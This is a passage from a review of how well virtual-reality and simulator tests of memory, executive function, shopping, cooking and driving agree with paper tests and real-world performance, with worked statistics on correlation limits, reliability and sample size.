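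Results for memory tests are similar. In *Systematic review of memory assessment in virtual reality*, Mancuso, Sarcinella and colleagues (2024) reviewed 24 studies that included people over 60. In one of the tests, participants memorise 12 items, answer a cashier's small talk and then fetch the items from a shop that also stocks 12 decoys, while other customers chat in the background. Mancuso and colleagues found that virtual memory tests generally agreed with conventional ones and were also associated with executive functions and overall cognitive performance. They count this second finding as a strength because people use these abilities together in daily life. It is a drawback, however, for a clinician who needs to know whether a patient's memory in particular has declined.

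Changing the equipment can alter who does well on a laboratory test, even when the task stays much the same. Seesjärvi and colleagues describe a study in which Armstrong's team gave people the Stroop test in a headset, on a flat screen and on paper. Reaction times in the headset correlated with those on the flat screen in all three parts of the test, at 0.64 to 0.75. The headset and paper versions correlated in only one part, at 0.49. For AULA, a letter-style attention test set in a virtual classroom, correlations with a flat-screen equivalent ranged from 0.36 to 0.79 in children aged 6 to 16.

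### What agreement can show

Suppose scores on a new virtual shopping test correlate 0.9 with scores on the Trail Making Test. The developers can say with some confidence that the two tests measure much the same abilities. But a clinic that already uses the paper test would learn little more from the virtual one.

A correlation of 0.2 is harder to interpret because it could have several explanations. The shop may measure something about daily life that the paper test misses, as it was built to do. Or its scores may contain a lot of random error, or depend on how well people handle the controller. The VRFCAT's correlation with a standard cognitive battery is ambiguous in the same way. Kirkham and colleagues add that a high correlation can also mislead, since two tests may agree because they share a fault.

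Some arithmetic shows how little agreement with a paper test reveals about daily life. Chaytor and colleagues' results imply a correlation of about 0.45 between paper tests and everyday ability, as measured by a rating scale. If a virtual test correlates with the paper tests by an amount a, and the paper tests correlate with everyday ability by an amount b, then the virtual test's own correlation with everyday ability must lie between these limits:

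ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The table sets b at 0.45 and tries several values of a.

| Virtual test's correlation with paper tests | Lowest possible correlation with everyday ability | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | −0.61 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | −0.18 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The average correlation between virtual and paper tests in Lee and colleagues' analysis was 0.43, so a virtual test could be an almost perfect guide to everyday ability or a badly misleading one. A negative correlation with everyday ability is unlikely in practice, because people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. But even a correlation of 0.80 with paper tests doesn't guarantee a useful link with daily life. As agreement with paper tests approaches 1, the highest possible correlation with everyday ability falls towards 0.45, because a virtual test that agreed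 perfectly with a paper test would predict everyday ability exactly as well as the paper test does.

Researchers could better interpret a low correlation by measuring each test's reliability, or how consistently it ranks the same people. Random error limits how strongly two tests can correlate to the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both tests have a reliability of 0.7, they cannot be expected to correlate above 0.7 even when they measure the same ability. An observed correlation of 0.43 would then correspond to about 0.61 between error-free scores, which would mean that the tests measure clearly different things. If both reliabilities were only 0.5, the same correlation would correspond to about 0.86, which would mean that the tests measure nearly the same thing but with a lot of random error.

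Studies of headset tests of executive functions rarely report reliability. Kirkham and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of adults and found none that tested people twice to check whether their scores were stable. Only the VR-EAL study reported any reliability figure, an internal consistency of 0.79. That is respectable, but it covers the whole battery and does not show how reliable the planning or attention scores are.

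Another problem was that several teams built tasks to imitate real life but checked them only against traditional tests. Only one of the 19 studies, of CAVIR, also used measures of how people function. Davison's team had people park a virtual car and arrange furniture, and compared their performance with their scores on the Stroop and Trail Making tests. One result was that people's Stroop scores correlated with how long they took to place a blue chair, which is hard to interpret clinically. Kirkham and colleagues suggest that a better check on a virtual parking task would be to have the same people park a real car in a controlled place. They point out that if scores on a parking task and the Stroop don't correlate, either test may be a poor measure of executive functions, or parking may not need the ability in question.

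Selective reporting makes the published correlations look more consistent than they are. Four of the 19 studies reported only the significant ones. In a space-themed game by Chicchi Giglioli's team, 10 of 36 correlations with standard tasks were significant. Chance alone would produce about two at the usual threshold, so the game and the tasks seem to have something in common. But the pattern is odd, because Stroop scores correlated with performance at repairing a valve but not at fighting aliens. A reader who saw only the significant results would take the valve result as support without learning that the alien-fighting correlation wasn't significant.

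### Nausea and dizziness

Some of the disagreement between virtual and paper tests probably comes from the equipment. The most obvious possible cause is cybersickness, meaning nausea or dizziness from using a virtual environment. Kirkham and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt more nauseous reacted more slowly (a correlation of 0.5). In another, people with worse symptoms were less accurate on a memory task in which they compared each item with one shown a few steps earlier (a correlation of −0.32).

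If nausea caused the slower reactions, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that someone one standard deviation more nauseous than average would typically react half a standard deviation more slowly. That is five points on the T-score scale used for Ruth's shopping trip. A patient might then appear to have a cognitive problem because the headset had made them ill.

Only four of Kirkham and colleagues' 19 studies measured cybersickness, and none of the four is reported to have tested whether it affected scores. In Davison's study, 11 of 40 participants mentioned mild motion sickness. People with a brain injury or dementia may cope less well with the same dizziness than healthy volunteers do, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Driving-simulator researchers face a related difficulty when they exclude drivers who feel sick.

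Newer equipment and careful design have reduced the problem. Seesjärvi and colleagues note that symptoms can arise when what people see conflicts with how their bodies are moving. The headset version of EPELI avoids some of this conflict because children don't glide through the apartment. According to the same paper, the child points at a circle on the floor, presses a button and appears there at once. The VR-EAL researchers also report that their battery does not cause cybersickness.

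Recent studies have found mild symptoms at most. In *Immersive virtual reality assessments of working memory and psychomotor skills*, Kourtesis, Lizarraga and MacPherson (2025) tested 66 adults aged 18 to 45, whose symptom ratings averaged 10.9 on a scale from 6 (no symptoms) to 42. Participants gave these ratings after the headset tasks, so some of the eyestrain or dizziness may have been there before. Measuring what the headset adds requires ratings from both before and after.

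### Practice with games and computers

People who play video games may also have an advantage unrelated to their ability to run errands, though the evidence is mixed. Seesjärvi and colleagues found no significant link between gaming background and scores among the 77 children who played EPELI in a headset, and the VR-EAL researchers found none among their 18 gamers and 23 non-gamers. These results are reassuring, but the samples were small. In a group of 77, a correlation weaker than about 0.22 would not reach the usual level of significance.

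A larger effect appeared in VStore, a virtual shop where people look for 12 items they have memorised, pay at a self-checkout and order a hot drink. Kirkham and colleagues report that familiarity with technology explained between 10% and 42% of the variance in three of its scores. By comparison, the average virtual test shares about 18% of its variance with established measures of executive functions. Some of the effect may be due to age, since older people tend to be slower and less used to new devices. Even so, a clinician who knew only a patient's VStore score could easily mistake inexperience for impairment.

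Desktop computers have the same problem, and headsets may reduce it. Kourtesis and colleagues had 66 participants take three standard tests both on a computer and in a headset. In one, participants repeated lists of digits. In another, they watched a series of blocks change colour and then selected them in the same or reverse order. The third measured how quickly they responded to a signal. On the computer, they used a mouse or keys, and in the headset they reached out and touched virtual objects without pressing any buttons.

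Experience with computers and games mattered more on the desktop than in the headset. When people had to choose between several responses, their age and their experience with games and computers together explained 27% of the variance in desktop reaction times. In the headset, none of these significantly predicted reaction times. Everybody has practised reaching for objects like a cube, but regular players have had more reason to learn to find the right key quickly.

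Kourtesis and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that headset scores were largely independent of gaming and computing experience. The correlation between gaming experience and choice reaction time was −0.36 on the desktop, which was significant, and −0.22 in the headset, which narrowly missed significance. However, the researchers did not test whether the two correlations differ from each other. The gap was wider for computing experience (−0.40 on the desktop and −0.14 in the headset). On the reversed block task, gaming experience explained 17% of the variance in the headset and 15% on the desktop, so the headset brought no improvement.

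The participants were also young and mostly comfortable with technology, and the tests were short laboratory tasks that didn't involve finding their way round a shop. The desktop comparison used a mouse and keyboard, so we can't tell from the results how a headset compares with a touchscreen, which the VRFCAT usually uses. The researchers expect older adults who have rarely used a computer to benefit most from reaching and touching, but these adults might also have more trouble with the headset itself.

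### Harder, or merely slower?

Equipment can lower everyone's scores as well as favour some people over others. In nine studies that compared virtual tests with paper or computerised ones, Neguț found that people did worse on the virtual version by an average of 0.77 standard deviations, though this estimate is very rough, with an interval from 0.05 to 1.50. Neguț's interpretation is that virtual environments make the tasks harder by demanding extra mental resources. Neguț speculates that virtual tests may therefore suit people with mild impairments, which ordinary tests can be too easy to reveal.

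Another possibility is that people need more time to move around and handle things in a virtual environment. The gap was 1.07 standard deviations for measures of time and 0.46 for measures of error, which fits this explanation, although extra thinking also takes time. The cause matters for Neguț's proposal because a harder test can reveal a mild planning problem if the planning itself is harder, but will mostly hide the problem if the test is only harder to operate.

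Kourtesis and colleagues' comparison shows how much time the movements can add. People took 0.27 seconds on average to press a key when a signal appeared on the desktop, and 0.48 seconds to reach out and touch a cube in the headset. The two sets of reaction times correlated only 0.36, so the change of equipment also altered who was fast and who was slow. New norms would solve the problem only if the headset had added the same fifth of a second to everybody's time, though they would be enough for virtual shop B. On the digit task, where the movements hardly matter, average scores were almost the same on both, and the two sets of scores correlated 0.68 for lists repeated in order.

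The size of the effect depends on the task. When children played EPELI both in a headset and on a flat screen, all the measures correlated between versions, but the children scored slightly better and checked the clock more often on the flat screen. A psychologist who uses clock checks to judge how well a child keeps track of time would therefore need separate norms for each version.

### Trail making in a headset

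In *Validity, diagnostic accuracy, and feasibility of trail making test in virtual reality*, Kourtesis, Ioakeimidou and colleagues (2026) tried a headset test on 84 people aged 60 to 89. Half had mild cognitive impairment, a decline in thinking that does not stop someone living independently. Neguț thought virtual tests might be especially suitable for people with a mild impairment. In the headset, numbered and lettered cubes float at different heights and distances. Participants select each cube by turning their head towards it and holding still for half a second. As on paper, only Part B includes letters.

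Everybody finished both parts. Cybersickness ratings fell slightly, from 9.0 before the session to 7.8 after it, on a scale that starts at 6. At least some older people with impaired thinking can therefore tolerate a headset when seated with a researcher beside them. The average completion times, in seconds, were as follows:

| Version | Healthy | Mild cognitive impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Part A, paper | 47 | 55 |
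| Part A, headset | 141 | 144 |
| Part B, paper | 111 | 147 |
| Part B, headset | 164 | 235 |

Part A took healthy people three times as long in the headset as on paper. The two groups' times differed modestly but significantly on paper, but the headset times did not distinguish the groups. Holding still on 25 cubes accounts for only about 12 of the extra seconds, so most of the extra time must have gone on searching and turning. Participants always did Part A before Part B, and some may still have been getting used to the method despite a tutorial and a practice round. Differences in how quickly people adapted could have hidden a small difference in thinking speed.

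On Part B, completion time separated patients from healthy people about as well in the headset as on paper. In both versions, a randomly chosen patient had a 76% chance of being slower than a randomly chosen healthy person, where 50% is no better than guessing. The headset program also recorded every wrong selection, and patients averaged 6.2 on Part B against 1.5 for healthy people. These error counts may prove to be the most useful thing the headset adds. They separated the groups better than errors on paper did, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

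The headset and paper versions agreed only partly. Among healthy people, times on the two versions correlated 0.49 on Part B and 0.38 on Part A. Among people with mild cognitive impairment, the correlations were 0.32 on Part B and 0.04 on Part A. When the researchers combined the groups, the Part B correlation was 0.52, higher than in either group alone, because the patients were slower on both versions. Four of the nine studies in Lee and colleagues' meta-analysis also mixed patients with healthy people. Part of the meta-analysis's average correlation may therefore reflect the difference between patients and healthy people, and the tests may agree less closely about differences among patients.

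The healthy group had 12.5 years of education on average and the patients 8.4, which complicates the comparison because people with less education tend to take longer on trail making whatever their health. Kourtesis and colleagues repeated the analysis with participants matched on education, and the results were in the same direction, but they accept that education may still explain some of the difference.

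A brief paper screen, the Mini-Addenbrooke's Cognitive Examination, did much better than either version. It includes learning a name and address, naming animals and drawing a clock, and it had a 96% chance of ranking a patient below a healthy person. It probably had an advantage, because clinicians had used a similar paper screen, the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, to help make the diagnoses. The diagnosis is also a poor guide to everyday difficulties. By definition, everyone with mild cognitive impairment still lives independently, so a test that identifies the condition perfectly might not pick out the people who have begun to struggle with their shopping.

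## The same errands in real and virtual places

Having the same people do the same job in a virtual shop and a real one checks the virtual shop more directly than comparing its results with those of paper tests. Researchers have seldom done this for complex daily tasks, partly because testing in a real shop involves the practical problems that virtual shops avoid.

In *Validation of the Virtual MET as an assessment tool for executive functions*, Rand, Basha Abu Rukan and colleagues (2009) tested nine people who had had a stroke, 20 healthy young adults and 20 healthy older adults. Participants did the errands test in a real shopping mall and a virtual version in the V-Mall simulated supermarket. Real and virtual scores correlated significantly among the stroke patients and the older adults. The virtual test also distinguished young adults from older adults, and stroke patients from healthy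 participants.

Rand and colleagues also aimed to relate the patients' scores to how independently they managed everyday tasks, but nine patients are too few to show whether the two are related. In a group that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so researchers would usually miss a moderate one.

Small groups also leave a lot of doubt about correlations that do reach significance. Suppose a study finds a correlation of 0.60 between real and virtual scores. On Fisher's z scale, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of people. Converted back to ordinary correlations, the intervals are:

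| People in the group | 95% interval around a correlation of 0.60 |
|---|---|
| 5 | −0.60 to 0.97 |
| 9 | −0.11 to 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.21 to 0.82 |
| 54 | 0.40 to 0.75 |

A significant correlation among nine people suggests that the two tests have something in common, but the sample is too small to show whether the virtual mall ranks people almost exactly as the real one does or only roughly. Rand and colleagues called their evidence initial and wanted to know, before clinics used the test, whether scores stay stable over time.

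### A mall and its replica

*Performance in complex life situations* (Kafri, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) compared 34 healthy adults, 17 young (average age 27) and 17 older (average age 71), in a small mall at an Israeli hospital and in a virtual replica with the same layout, scale and appearance. Participants visited the two malls in separate sessions, and the researchers alternated which came first.

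In the real mall, participants bought six items, found four pieces of information and met the examiner at a set time and place. The virtual errands were equivalent, except that participants told the examiner at a set time how many things they had bought. In the virtual mall, they walked on a treadmill that adjusted to their pace, facing a 52-inch screen and wearing a harness in case they fell. They steered with a joystick on the handrail and reached out to buy things. The table gives the average results.

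| Measure | Young, real | Young, virtual | Older, real | Older, virtual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error score (0 to 133) | 1.9 | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Total time (minutes) | 11.4 | 9.6 | 15.1 | 14.3 |
| Route efficiency (%) | 61 | 84 | 59 | 69 |
| Walking speed (metres per second) | 1.23 | 0.50 | 1.18 | 0.48 |
| Stride length (metres) | 1.33 | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.67 |
| Number of strides | 76 | 76 | 111 | 107 |
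| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 96 | 88 | 86 | 81 |

Older adults made more errors than young adults in both malls, by 2.3 points in the real one and 3.0 in the virtual one. The virtual mall therefore showed relative validity for the age comparison, because the difference had the same direction and a similar size in both.

The evidence for absolute validity is weaker, although error scores did not differ significantly between the two malls. The scale runs to 133 and no group averaged much above 5, so these healthy shoppers had little room to do better in one mall than in the other. The groups were also small, and a technical fault lost the virtual scores of three people. If an older person's real and virtual scores were unrelated, the spread of scores would be consistent with a true difference of anywhere from about one error fewer in the virtual mall to nearly three more. A difference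 of three errors would be larger than the difference between younger and older shoppers in the real mall.

Kafri and colleagues don't report whether the people who made the most errors in the real mall also made the most in the replica, although nearly everyone had a score from both. Within each age group, the replica could produce the same average as the real mall and still rank individuals differently, as virtual shop A did.

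Similar totals can also come from different behaviour. People walked about 40% as fast in the virtual mall as in the real one, yet they finished slightly sooner, so something else must have saved them time, perhaps shorter routes or the absence of queues. Kafri and colleagues used the number of strides as a stand-in for distance and found no difference between the malls. But a virtual stride was only a little over half as long as a real one. Multiplying average stride count by average stride length gives roughly 55 metres of walking in the virtual mall and 100 in the real one for young adults, and 70 and 145 for older adults.

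Both groups also had higher route efficiency in the replica, which fits the shorter distances. Route efficiency is the share of errands that a person reached by going directly from one errand to the nearest next one. Kafri and colleagues suggest that the screen let people see several shops at once, with no passers-by in the way. Participants had also just practised in the simulated mall for 5 to 10 minutes, which may have taught them the layout. Whatever the reason, a therapist who used the replica to judge how well someone plans a route would probably overestimate that ability.

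The virtual mall reproduced the physical side of shopping least well. Participants' heart rates were higher in the real mall (the paper's abstract has this backwards), but they rated the virtual trip as more effort. In the virtual mall, they also had to steer with a joystick while controlling a treadmill, which added a second task to the errands.

Scores in the virtual mall did not correlate with the Trail Making Test. Kafri and colleagues see this as a challenge to the virtual mall, because the test predicts some everyday difficulties in older people. But the real mall is an uncertain standard for comparison, because older adults' times on Part B of the test correlated −0.53 with their total time there. This would mean that people who were slower on the test finished their shopping sooner. Either the sign is a misprint or the result is a fluke of a very small sample.

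### A cafeteria, a mock shop and a screen

Shorter errands make the comparison easier to arrange. Borgnis and colleagues describe the Adapted Four-Item Shopping Task, in which people buy four listed items within a budget from brands that differ in price. In one virtual version, a camera tracks the shopper, who moves along the aisles by "touching" arrows on a television screen and chooses a product by holding a hand over its photo.

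*Rehabilitation tools along the reality continuum* (2012) reports early results from a small hospital cafeteria, a physical mock-up of a shop and the virtual shop. Five people with stroke and six controls took part. The patients were slower than the controls, and both groups took longest in the virtual shop.

The mock-up helps explain why people were slower in the virtual shop. Both shops are simulated, but only the virtual one replaces ordinary reaching and walking with gestures at a screen. If pretending to shop slowed people down, they should have been slow in the mock-up too. The delay therefore probably came from the controls, although a sample of 11 people is too small to confirm this. The patients' performance correlated across the three settings, but with five patients even a correlation of 0.85 would not be statistically significant.

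Nir-Hadad, Weiss and colleagues (2017) followed this with *A virtual shopping task for the assessment of executive functions*, which compared 19 people with stroke and 20 healthy people of similar age and the same mix of sexes. Everyone shopped in both the cafeteria and the virtual shop, with the order balanced across participants. Kafri and colleagues describe the outcome as similar to Rand's, with high correlations between real and virtual performance. Patients also did worse than healthy people on the virtual task. Nineteen patients are enough to show that the real and virtual rankings broadly agree, but far too few to set a score below which a patient should not shop alone.

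Kizony, Segal and colleagues (2017), in *Executive functions in young and older adults while performing a shopping task*, had 20 older and 34 young healthy adults do the four-item task in a real mall and a simulated one. The age groups differed mainly in the simulation, where the older adults took longer and made more mistakes.

The simulation may have revealed a mild decline that the noise and queues of a real mall hid, and Borgnis and colleagues treat the test as a measure of age-related decline in executive functions. Alternatively, the older adults may have had more trouble with the controls, which in this version were a keyboard and mouse. They needed longer training and found the simulation less usable, which favours the explanation based on the controls. But they also did worse on the Trail Making Test, so some of the gap could be cognitive. Real and simulated performance correlated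 for the time people took to buy their first item, which is a small part of the errand.

In *Comparison of Occupational Performance in Immersive Virtual and Real Environments* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), ten stroke patients did a shopping errand both in a virtual-reality headset and in real life. In the virtual version, they memorised a shopping list in a virtual home, took a lift and a bus to the shop, bought the goods and went back. In the real version, they took a lift from the laboratory to a hospital shop about 120 metres away. The researchers lengthened or shortened the list to find how many items each patient could buy without a mistake.

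The median score was 3.5 items in both settings. Every figure Wei and colleagues report for this score is the same in both, including its correlations with three other tests, so each patient probably managed the same number of items both times. This is the closest individual match in any of these studies, though the measure is coarse. About half the patients scored between three and five, and patients could repeat the task until they reached their best result.

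The median time was similar in the headset (605 seconds) and in reality (583 seconds), but individual patients' times often differed. Roughly a quarter were at least 98 seconds faster in the headset, and another quarter were at least 72 seconds slower. The medians were similar partly because Wei and colleagues had picked a real route that takes a healthy adult about as long as the virtual one. Two more patients dropped out, one because the headset made her feel sick and the other because the real shopping was exhausting. Wei and colleagues say it is too early to conclude that virtual shopping is as good a test as real shopping.

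### Hidden tokens in a museum

*Effect of age on spatial memory performance* (Korman, Weiss and colleagues, 2019) found much less agreement. Twenty young and 17 older healthy adults searched for hidden tokens in an archaeological museum and on a computer. In the museum, they walked between iPods on stands, 2 to 30 metres apart, and touched each screen to check for a token. On the computer, they clicked on squares in a similar arrangement. An attempt ended if they returned to a place where they had already found a token or had looked during the current search, so they had to remember where they had been. The rounds had four, five and then six hiding places.

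Korman and colleagues measured speed in seconds per touch or click. Young adults averaged 1.4 seconds on the computer and 7.8 in the museum, while older adults averaged 2.3 and 12.9. Older adults took 66% longer in both places. The researchers conclude that the real setting affected older people more, but they base this on the absolute gap, which grew from about one second to about five.

The age gap in success rates was smaller in the museum than on the computer. On the computer, 75% of young adults and 35% of older adults completed every level at the first attempt. In the museum, 40% and 25% did, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Whether the age gap was larger, smaller or the same in the museum therefore depends on the measure.

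Individual speeds in the real and virtual settings barely matched, with a correlation of 0.23 among young adults and −0.25 among older adults. The groups were small, so the 95% intervals are wide, but their upper limits of about 0.6 for the young adults and 0.3 for the older adults make a strong match unlikely.

Korman and colleagues suggest that the two versions may draw on different mental processes, but the scoring offers a simpler explanation. Participants probably spent most of their time in the museum walking, and people who walk fast aren't necessarily quick with a mouse. The speed score also leaves out failed attempts, which show forgetting most clearly. Comparing how often each person failed in the two settings would have tested memory better.

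The museum and replica mall studies both suggest that researchers need to validate each score separately. In Kafri and colleagues' mall study, error scores followed similar patterns in the real and virtual settings, but walking speed and route efficiency did not, even though all of these measures came from the same people on the same trip.

### Kitchens and coffee machines

Virtual and real kitchens are easier to compare than virtual and real shops because a rehabilitation centre often has a real kitchen. Zhang, Abreu and colleagues (2003), in *A virtual reality environment for evaluation of a daily living skill*, tested 54 people with traumatic brain injury at a residential centre. Each person prepared a meal in a virtual kitchen and a real one, and repeated both within three weeks.

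Scores in the two kitchens correlated at 0.63, with a 95% interval of about 0.44 to 0.77. Zhang and colleagues also measured how stable the virtual scores were, which few of these studies do, and found a reliability of 0.76. If scores in the real kitchen were equally reliable, the correlation without random error would be about 0.83. This is good evidence that the virtual kitchen ranks patients much as a real kitchen does, but it doesn't establish that patients take as long or make as many mistakes in one as in the other.

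The patients were at different stages of recovery, and a wide range of ability tends to raise a correlation. Therapists mostly need help with patients in the middle of that range, among whom virtual and real scores might correlate less strongly. Virtual scores also correlated 0.56 with IQ, almost as strongly as with real cooking, so part of the agreement may reflect general ability. They still helped predict real performance in a regression, which estimates what each measure contributes alongside others. They correlated only 0.30 with an occupational therapist's evaluation of meal preparation.

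Allain, Foloppe and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Everyday Action Deficits in Alzheimer's Disease*, used a narrower task, making coffee. Twenty-four people with Alzheimer's disease and 32 healthy older people did it with a real machine and with a virtual one on a screen. The patients did worse with both, and virtual scores predicted real ones. *Virtual reality and neuropsychological assessment* reports the same pattern for 19 people with traumatic brain injury and 19 healthy adults.

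The brain-injury study concludes from a regression that performance on the virtual coffee task "matched" that on the real one. But a regression can show a close relationship even if every participant makes twice as many mistakes on the virtual task, so the coffee studies support relative validity, not absolute validity.

### When patients and healthy people share a correlation

*The Ecological and Construct Validity of a Newly Developed Measure* (Renison, Ponsford and colleagues, 2012) compared tasks in a real and a virtual library, with 30 people with traumatic brain injury and 30 healthy controls. Scores in the two libraries correlated significantly, and the patients did worse than the controls in the virtual one. The participants also took five established tests of executive functions, and only one, a modified version of Shallice and Burgess's six-task exercise, separated the groups.

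As with trail making in a headset, the difference between patients and healthy people may account for part of this correlation. Suppose that patients average two standard deviations worse than healthy people in both libraries, but that the real ranking within each group has nothing to do with the virtual ranking. If the groups are of equal size, the correlation across everybody will still be 0.5. In general, when the gap is d standard deviations in both settings, the correlation it creates is:

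r = d² ÷ (d² + 4)

Pooling the young and older adults in Kafri and colleagues' mall study would also produce a correlation between real and virtual errors. The published averages and spreads imply that it would be about 0.3, even if people's errors relative to their own age group in the real mall were unrelated to those in the virtual one. Clinicians usually know already that their patients have a brain injury and want to know which of them will struggle most. Only a correlation among patients can show whether a test helps with that. Zhang and colleagues' result is valuable partly because everyone in their sample was a patient.

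### Finishing the task and doing it well

Many people can finish a simple kitchen task in either the real or the virtual setting, so the counts of completed steps may match perfectly and still be useless. In *Preliminary validation of the Virtual Kitchen Challenge*, Holmqvist, Jobson and colleagues (2024) tested 20 older adults, six of them with mild cognitive impairment, on the touchscreen breakfast and lunch. The participants completed 31 of the 32 steps on average.

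People can differ more in efficiency than in how many steps they complete. Holmqvist and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which the program's efficiency scores correlated with performance of the same tasks with real objects. On the touchscreen, healthy older adults completed as many steps as young adults, but they were slower, touched the screen more often and spent a larger share of the time not touching it, possibly because they were deciding what to do next. Age had also affected efficiency more than completion when people worked with real objects.

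Another kitchen comparison had a less favorable result. Faria, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Ecologically valid virtual reality-based technologies for assessment and rehabilitation*, review 70 studies of people with brain injuries. In one, researchers compared the errors that 50 stroke patients made when preparing a hot drink in reality and on a touchscreen, and concluded that the virtual task posed a different challenge from the one it was supposed to simulate. The study was nearly as large as Zhang and colleagues', so its result can't be dismissed as an accident of a small sample.

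Patients' own knowledge of cooking may explain some disagreements between real and virtual results. *Cooking breakfast after a brain injury*, which compares a computerised breakfast task with real cooking, warns that patients may deliberately ignore the instructions and cook as they would for other people. A program would mark that as a failure, even though it might be sensible in a real kitchen. The paper proposes making the tasks more alike by asking patients to cook real eggs, coffee, sausage, pancakes and toast in five and a half minutes. If they also struggled with that, the time limit might explain their difficulty better than the use of a computer.

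## Driving simulators compared with driving on the road

Driving researchers have an agreed real-world test to check their simulators against, which researchers who build virtual shops and kitchens lack. Licensing authorities use an examiner's road test to decide who may drive alone, and doctors can refer a patient for one if they doubt the patient's fitness to drive. Driving researchers have also had longer to make the comparison, since the first driving simulator dates from 1934, according to *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions* (Groeger and Murphy, 2020).

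A road test can't safely include many of the situations that matter most. *Impact of left vs. right hemisphere stroke on driving* (2026) lists events that often don't come up during a road test, such as a pedestrian stepping out unexpectedly or a vehicle suddenly blocking the road. An examiner can't ethically have someone walk in front of a patient's car. In Groeger and Murphy's simulator, a pedestrian walks into the road two or four seconds before the car would hit them. If the driver reacts too late, the program moves the pedestrian out of the way.

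Road tests also have weaknesses, because traffic differs from one test to the next and people may drive more carefully with an examiner beside them. Researchers don't always check how consistent their road test is. For example, *On-Road Driving Remediation After Acquired Brain Injury* (2026) uses an 18-kilometre road assessment as its main outcome but did not specifically test the reliability or validity of its routes. If a simulator and a road test disagree, some of the error may therefore be in the road test.

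### Forty-four comparisons

Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019), in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, found 44 studies that directly compared driving in a simulator with driving on the road, using measures such as average speed, lane position and number of errors. In about half of the studies, the simulator achieved absolute validity (the same scores as on the road) or relative validity (the same ranking or pattern of differences). In a third, it achieved neither.

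This count may overstate the simulators' validity, because researchers often infer absolute validity from the lack of a significant difference, and a small study can easily miss a real difference. Groeger and Murphy make this point about an earlier review by Mullen's team, in which only six of 33 studies showed absolute validity. Three of the six concerned speed.

Simulators range from a desktop screen with a toy-like steering wheel to a real car body on a moving platform. They differ in fidelity, meaning how closely they reproduce the sights, movements and responses of real driving. Wynne and colleagues found no straightforward relationship between fidelity and validity, so more elaborate simulators do not necessarily give more valid results.

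In Groeger and Murphy's own experiment, thirty licensed drivers used two simulators that ran the same software. One had a full-size car surrounded by projected scenery, and the other had a desk with three screens. The drivers also drove for half an hour on real roads while an experienced assessor recorded their faults under the rules of the Irish driving test. Average scores in the two simulators were largely the same, so the real car body made little difference. But scores in either simulator had little relation to the faults the assessor recorded.

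With 30 drivers, a correlation below about 0.36 would not be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a modest relationship. The simulated and real drives also tested different things. In one simulated task, drivers sounded the horn whenever the car in front braked, while on the road the assessor looked for faults in skills such as signalling and using mirrors. A further reason, Groeger and Murphy suggest, is that driving consists of many largely separate skills. People who did well on one simulated task did not reliably do well on another, and different kinds of fault on the road were only weakly related. If they are right, a simulator score can predict a road test only as far as both cover the same skills.

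Researchers sometimes call a simulator valid without comparing driving in it with driving on a road. *Lane departure on combined curves* (2026) used a simulator with a complete car cab on a motion system that can travel 20 metres. As evidence of the simulator's validity, the paper reports that at least 75% of participants did not feel sick, stopped within two metres of a stop line and judged the size of traffic signs accurately. These are sensible checks on the equipment, but they don't show that people drive in the simulator as they do on a road.

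Researchers can also dismiss a simulator too quickly. *Comparing Truck Driving Performance in a Simulator and Instrumented Vehicle* reports that drivers left their lane 0.48 times a minute in the simulator and 0.19 times on the road, and concludes that simulation may be unsuitable for testing how people drive on the road. The averages alone can't show this. The simulator, like virtual shop B, may only need its own pass mark.

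### The same age gap but a different ranking

Aksan, Hacker and colleagues (2016), in *Correspondence between Simulator and On-Road Drive Performance*, compared simulator and on-road driving task by task, looking at both group differences and individual rankings. They analysed simulator results for 79 drivers, 42 younger (average age 35) and 37 older (average age 77). The drivers sat in a full car cab that did not move, with a 180-degree view ahead, and did up to four drives of 15 to 18 minutes each. Sixty-two also drove an 18-mile route in real traffic. A driving instructor who did not know their simulator results counted their errors from video.

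The table shows average error counts on the road. The last column gives the correlation between people's simulator scores and their road errors in the same task.

| Driving task | Road errors, younger | Road errors, older | Significant age difference | Correlation between settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lanes | 1.9 | 4.1 | In both settings | 0.36 |
| Keeping in lane | 4.4 | 7.0 | In both settings | 0.37 |
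| Controlling speed | 2.0 | 3.8 | In both settings | 0.16 |
| Stopping | 3.3 | 2.9 | In neither | 0.13 |
| Turning | 4.4 | 4.8 | In neither | 0.22 |
| Overall | 18.3 | 25.5 | In both settings | 0.44 |

Older drivers did significantly worse than younger drivers on the same tasks in the simulator as on the road, and the other two tasks showed no significant age difference in either setting. Individual rankings matched less well, with significant correlations only for changing lanes, keeping in lane and overall performance.

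For speed control, the published averages and spreads imply that the age gap alone would produce a correlation of about 0.14 between the simulator and the road, almost as high as the 0.16 that Aksan and colleagues found. Among drivers of similar age, then, speed control in the simulator barely predicted speed errors on the road. Without the age gap, the overall correlation of 0.44 would also fall to roughly 0.3.

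These figures are too imprecise to support the conclusion that the simulator works for changing lanes and fails for turning. With 62 drivers, the 95% interval around the correlation of 0.44 runs from about 0.21 to 0.62, and the correlation for turning only just missed significance.

The simulator was also better at identifying weak drivers than at showing which skills they were weak in. Lane changing in the simulator correlated 0.40 with speed errors on the road, a stronger correlation than for speed control in the simulator. A researcher could use this simulator with some confidence to compare age groups, but an instructor could not rely on it to decide whether a particular driver needs lessons in speed control or in turning.

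### Weaving and following after taking THC

Caffò, Tinella and colleagues (2020) point out in *The Drives for Driving Simulation* that a measure that is valid in one simulator may not be valid in another. Different measures from the same simulator also need to be checked separately, as in the virtual mall, and a drug experiment illustrates this. In *Comparing treatment effects of oral THC on simulated and on-the-road driving performance*, Veldstra, Bosker and colleagues (2015) gave 24 experienced drivers capsules containing 10 milligrams of THC, the main active compound in cannabis, 20 milligrams of THC, or a placebo. Each driver took all three on separate days, without knowing which was which, and each day drove on a motorway and then in a simulator.

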